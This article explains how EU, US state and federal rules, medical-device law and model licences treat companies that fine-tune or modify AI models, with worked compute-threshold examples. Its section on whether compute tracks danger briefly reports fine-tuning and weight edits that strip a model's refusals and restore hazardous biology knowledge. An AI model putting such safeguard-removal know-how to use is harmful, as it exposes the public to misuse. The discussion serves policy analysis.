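The fallback applies if the modifier can't be expected to know how much computing power the original model took and can't estimate it. The threshold then becomes a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, and a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. In this example, not knowing the original figure makes the threshold 30 times lower. A modifier therefore has good reason to look for the model's size and the amount of training data, which the formula uses to estimate the computing power. Under the guidelines, the estimate can be off by up to 30%.

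An earlier draft would have covered many more companies. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* describes a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ operations, which the 70-billion-parameter model would reach after about 7 billion tokens. The final version sets the threshold as a share of the computing power used to train the original model, because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing power. A fixed threshold would treat two companies differently for using the same training file on models of different sizes.

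The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the test today and calls it "primarily forward-looking". A company that retrains constantly could meet it sooner. If it trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 2 billion tokens every five hours, as often as Cursor can release a checkpoint, it would pass 2.4 trillion tokens in about 35 weeks. The guidelines don't specify whether a modifier should add up a series of small updates, and such a company's duties as a model provider, if any, could depend on this.

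The computing that counts as training also depends on the model. For a model without systemic risk, only computing that directly contributes to changes in the weights counts. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, a provider must also count other computing, such as that used to generate private synthetic training data, even for examples it later discarded. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model whose answers it used for distillation.

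Under these counting rules, a modified model can pass the systemic-risk threshold even though its modifier stays below the threshold for becoming a provider. Suppose the original training took 9 × 10²⁴ operations and a modifier adds 2 × 10²⁴. The modification is only 22% of the original, so it fails the one-third test. But the total for systemic risk includes the training behind any weights a model builds on, so the modified model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission could still find the change significant, since the one-third test is only indicative.

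### What a new provider has to do

A modifier that passes the test doesn't have to document the whole model. Its paperwork covers the modification:

- technical documentation for regulators, and information for companies that build the model into products
- a copyright policy for the data it added
- a public summary of that data

A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the European Commission presumes the modified version does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model and reduce its risks.

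If a modified model has no systemic risk and the modifier releases it, including its weights, under a free and open-source licence, the modifier doesn't need a representative or the technical documentation. The modifier still needs the copyright policy and the data summary.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can have a model recalled from the market.

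The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Others covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. These companies could use it if the model's developer failed to supply the information the Act requires.

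### When a small change creates a high-risk system

The AI Act regulates AI systems separately from models. The system is the finished product, such as a shop's chatbot with its model, prompt, filters and help pages. Systems used for certain purposes, including recruitment, education and law enforcement, count as high-risk regardless of how much training the model has had.

Suppose the shop fine-tunes a model on 400 old job applications, marked "interview" or "reject", to rank new applicants. The modification is millions of times below the threshold, but the resulting product is probably a high-risk system, and the shop would be its provider. The shop would need to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep records, arrange human oversight and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before using it.

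Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the original provider didn't plan for in its assessment and that either affects whether the system complies with the Act or alters its intended purpose. In each case, the original provider stops being the provider of that system. It has to cooperate with the new provider unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

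| | Provider of a general-purpose model | Provider of a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a modifier the provider | A significant change, usually judged by the one-third test | A new name, a substantial modification or a new high-risk purpose |
| Whether a few hundred examples can be enough | Almost never | Yes |
| When the duties apply | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | From December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for safety parts of regulated products |

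The high-risk dates come from the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that postponed this part of the Act. Mayer Brown explains that systems already in service before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company with an old recruitment tool could therefore avoid the rules by leaving it unchanged, even if retraining would make it fairer.

Under draft guidance from May 2026, a recruitment tool that shortlists or scores candidates would be high-risk, but one that checks job adverts for discriminatory wording would not. If a provider advertises a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the guidance treats those uses as part of the system's purpose. The shop should therefore state in writing that its customer chatbot isn't for hiring, and make sure nobody uses it that way.

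When retraining an existing high-risk system amounts to a substantial modification is less clear. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted in June that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this and on how to divide responsibility between the companies involved. If the shop licensed a ranking tool and retrained it on its own applications, it would have to judge for itself whether the original assessment still held.

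### Does computing power track danger?

The one-third test is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Lu and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples to make Llama 3.1 8B answer most harmful prompts. If the examples averaged 200 tokens, one pass would take about 10¹⁶ operations, less than one three-millionth of even the lower fallback threshold. The shop's harmless job on a 70-billion-parameter model would take over three times as much compute as that. Someone who removes refusals by editing the weights directly might use no training compute.

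Adding dangerous knowledge takes more training, but still far less than a third of the original amount. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens to restore biology knowledge to models first trained on 550 billion. A third of that original training would be about 183 billion tokens, roughly 600 times what they used.

The Commission calls computing power an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do but defends it as easy to estimate. An easy estimate matters to a small company, which can multiply two numbers but might not be able to afford a full set of safety tests to find out whether it has any duties. A threshold low enough to cover those 1,000 examples would also cover the shop and nearly everyone else who fine-tunes a model. Most of them would have to write documentation that made nobody safer, while criminals would ignore the rule.

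The underlying legal test is broader than computing power and covers any significant change in capabilities or systemic risk. In principle, the Commission could apply it to a small modification that turned a very capable model into a tool for attacks. But modifiers have little reason to expect this, because the Commission says in its FAQ that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they pass the one-third computing threshold.

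The EU's Digital Omnibus also bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown, the ban covers anyone who uses a system to make such material, and anyone who puts a system on the EU market for that purpose or without reasonable measures to prevent it. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban has no compute threshold, so it would apply to a business that sold an image generator fine-tuned for this purpose on a few dozen photographs.

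### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes operations used in the original training and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the main training run and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold.

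California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power a person has used or intends to use, so modifying a frontier model doesn't by itself make someone a frontier developer. On the most natural reading, a company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with 10¹⁸ operations has no duties under SB 53, even if it trains out every refusal. California's test is stricter than the EU's one-third test in one respect and looser in another. It is looser in that someone who modifies a relatively small model could become a provider in the EU while falling far below California's threshold.

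A developer must publish a report on a frontier model's intended uses and restrictions before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. These developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Because the statute sets no numerical test, an update like GPT-4o's might require a report from one company but not from another.

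SB 53 also requires a developer to report to the state within 15 days if someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury. The rule would not cover a hidden change that made a model favour one shoe shop. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Its main duties apply to developers that meet the same thresholds as in California, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, so it also leaves out the ordinary modifier. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million.

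The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, even if the new model took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That would have addressed a weakness of compute thresholds, because distillation can transfer abilities with little compute. The EU guidelines, by contrast, let the developer of a distilled model leave the larger model's training out of its compute count.

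### Federal testing and export controls

The US government has no equivalent of the EU's rules for people who modify models. In August 2026 the White House left open-weight models out of its plan for voluntary government testing before release, so neither a company that publishes weights nor someone who publishes a modified copy is asked to submit them under the plan.

Despite the exclusion, the government can still test a model later. Government testers didn't need Moonshot's permission to download Kimi K3, and they could test a popular modified version in the same way, but they would learn what it could do only after everyone else had access to it.

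Export controls have had a more immediate effect, though on hosted models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a directive that the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on 12 June, requiring a licence before Anthropic could export Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, including one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

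The directive raised the question of whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the customer receives answers while the weights stay on the provider's computers. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but it is debatable whether a chatbot's reply qualifies. The shutdown was temporary, and by 1 September Anthropic had put the next version, Fable 5.1, on general sale.

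Whatever its legal basis, the directive had an effect because one company could switch the models off, which nobody could do to a model whose weights are published. US export rules also generally exclude software and technology already publicly available without restriction. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if the government applies them at the right points. They would have to apply before publication, or to something other than the weights, such as the chips needed to run a very large model.

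### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

Medical-device law addresses how a maker can keep retraining a product without seeking approval every time, a question that general AI law mostly leaves open. In the United States, a significant change to an approved device normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, Congress has let makers include a "predetermined change control plan" in their original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without applying again.

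Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the maker should describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The testing plan should cover the data, the retraining method, the results a new version must achieve, and how the maker will release the update and tell users about it.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model every three months on scans from new hospitals. Each new version would have to find at least 92% of pneumonia cases in a fixed set of scans, give no more false alarms than the approved version, and do equally well on images from each brand of scanner. If it found only 90%, the company would have to keep the old version. The plan wouldn't let the company train the model to detect lung cancer as well, because that would change what the device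 is for.

This is a stricter version of the limits a developer could set for an automated training cycle, because a regulator sees the limits before the first update and can reject them. It works because the device has a narrow job and doctors can check its answers. A general chatbot has no equivalent of the fixed set of X-rays, so it would be hard to say what a figure like 92% should measure.

The plan covers the manufacturer's own changes. Someone else who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use can become a "remanufacturer", with a manufacturer's duties. That test depends on what the change does to the device, regardless of how much computing it took.

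The EU has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Changes don't count as a substantial modification if the provider planned them and recorded them in its original assessment. A company that licenses such a system could ask the provider to include likely retraining in that assessment, which would be much easier than arguing later about whether the retraining was a substantial modification.

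### What licences and hosting sites can enforce

A licence may give the original developer a claim against someone who modifies a model, even where no regulator has one. The strength of that claim depends on the licence's terms. OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute it. Modifiers must keep certain notices and mark changed files, but the licence doesn't forbid them from training the model to stop refusing requests.

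Meta's terms for Llama 3.3 are stricter, with an acceptable use policy that bans many harmful uses and the deliberate removal of safety measures. Someone who strips the model's refusals could lose the right to use it. To enforce the terms, Meta would have to find the person, prove the breach and perhaps sue in another country. An anonymous hobbyist therefore has little to fear, though a company with customers and a reputation will take the risk seriously.

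Whether copyright protects weights is also unsettled, because training software, not a human author, sets the numbers. Without copyright, a developer would have to rely mainly on the licence as a contract, which is harder to enforce against someone who got the file from a third party and never agreed to the terms.

The EU's definition of a free and open-source licence affects how many restrictions a developer will want to add. The European Commission denies the exemption from paperwork to models whose licences forbid commercial use or require large companies to get separate permission. Meta's licence requires such permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A licence can keep the exemption and still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and doesn't discriminate. Under the same definition,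 anyone who modifies a model must be free to distribute their version under different terms, so the next user may receive it without the original licence's safety conditions.

Hosting sites can act faster than a court. Hugging Face can take down a file or limit who downloads it under its own rules, without proving that the uploader broke the law. A developer can also send the site a copyright complaint, though the complaint has no basis if the weights have no copyright. Under US law, a site that wants to keep its protection from liability will usually remove the file after a complaint. The uploader can object, and the site may then restore the file unless the developer sues.

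Under the EU guidelines, a company that develops a model and uploads it to someone else's site is the provider and has the main duties. Hugging Face therefore doesn't become the provider of the thousands of modified models it stores. Most of the people who uploaded them won't be providers either, because their modifications use far less than one third of the original model's training compute.
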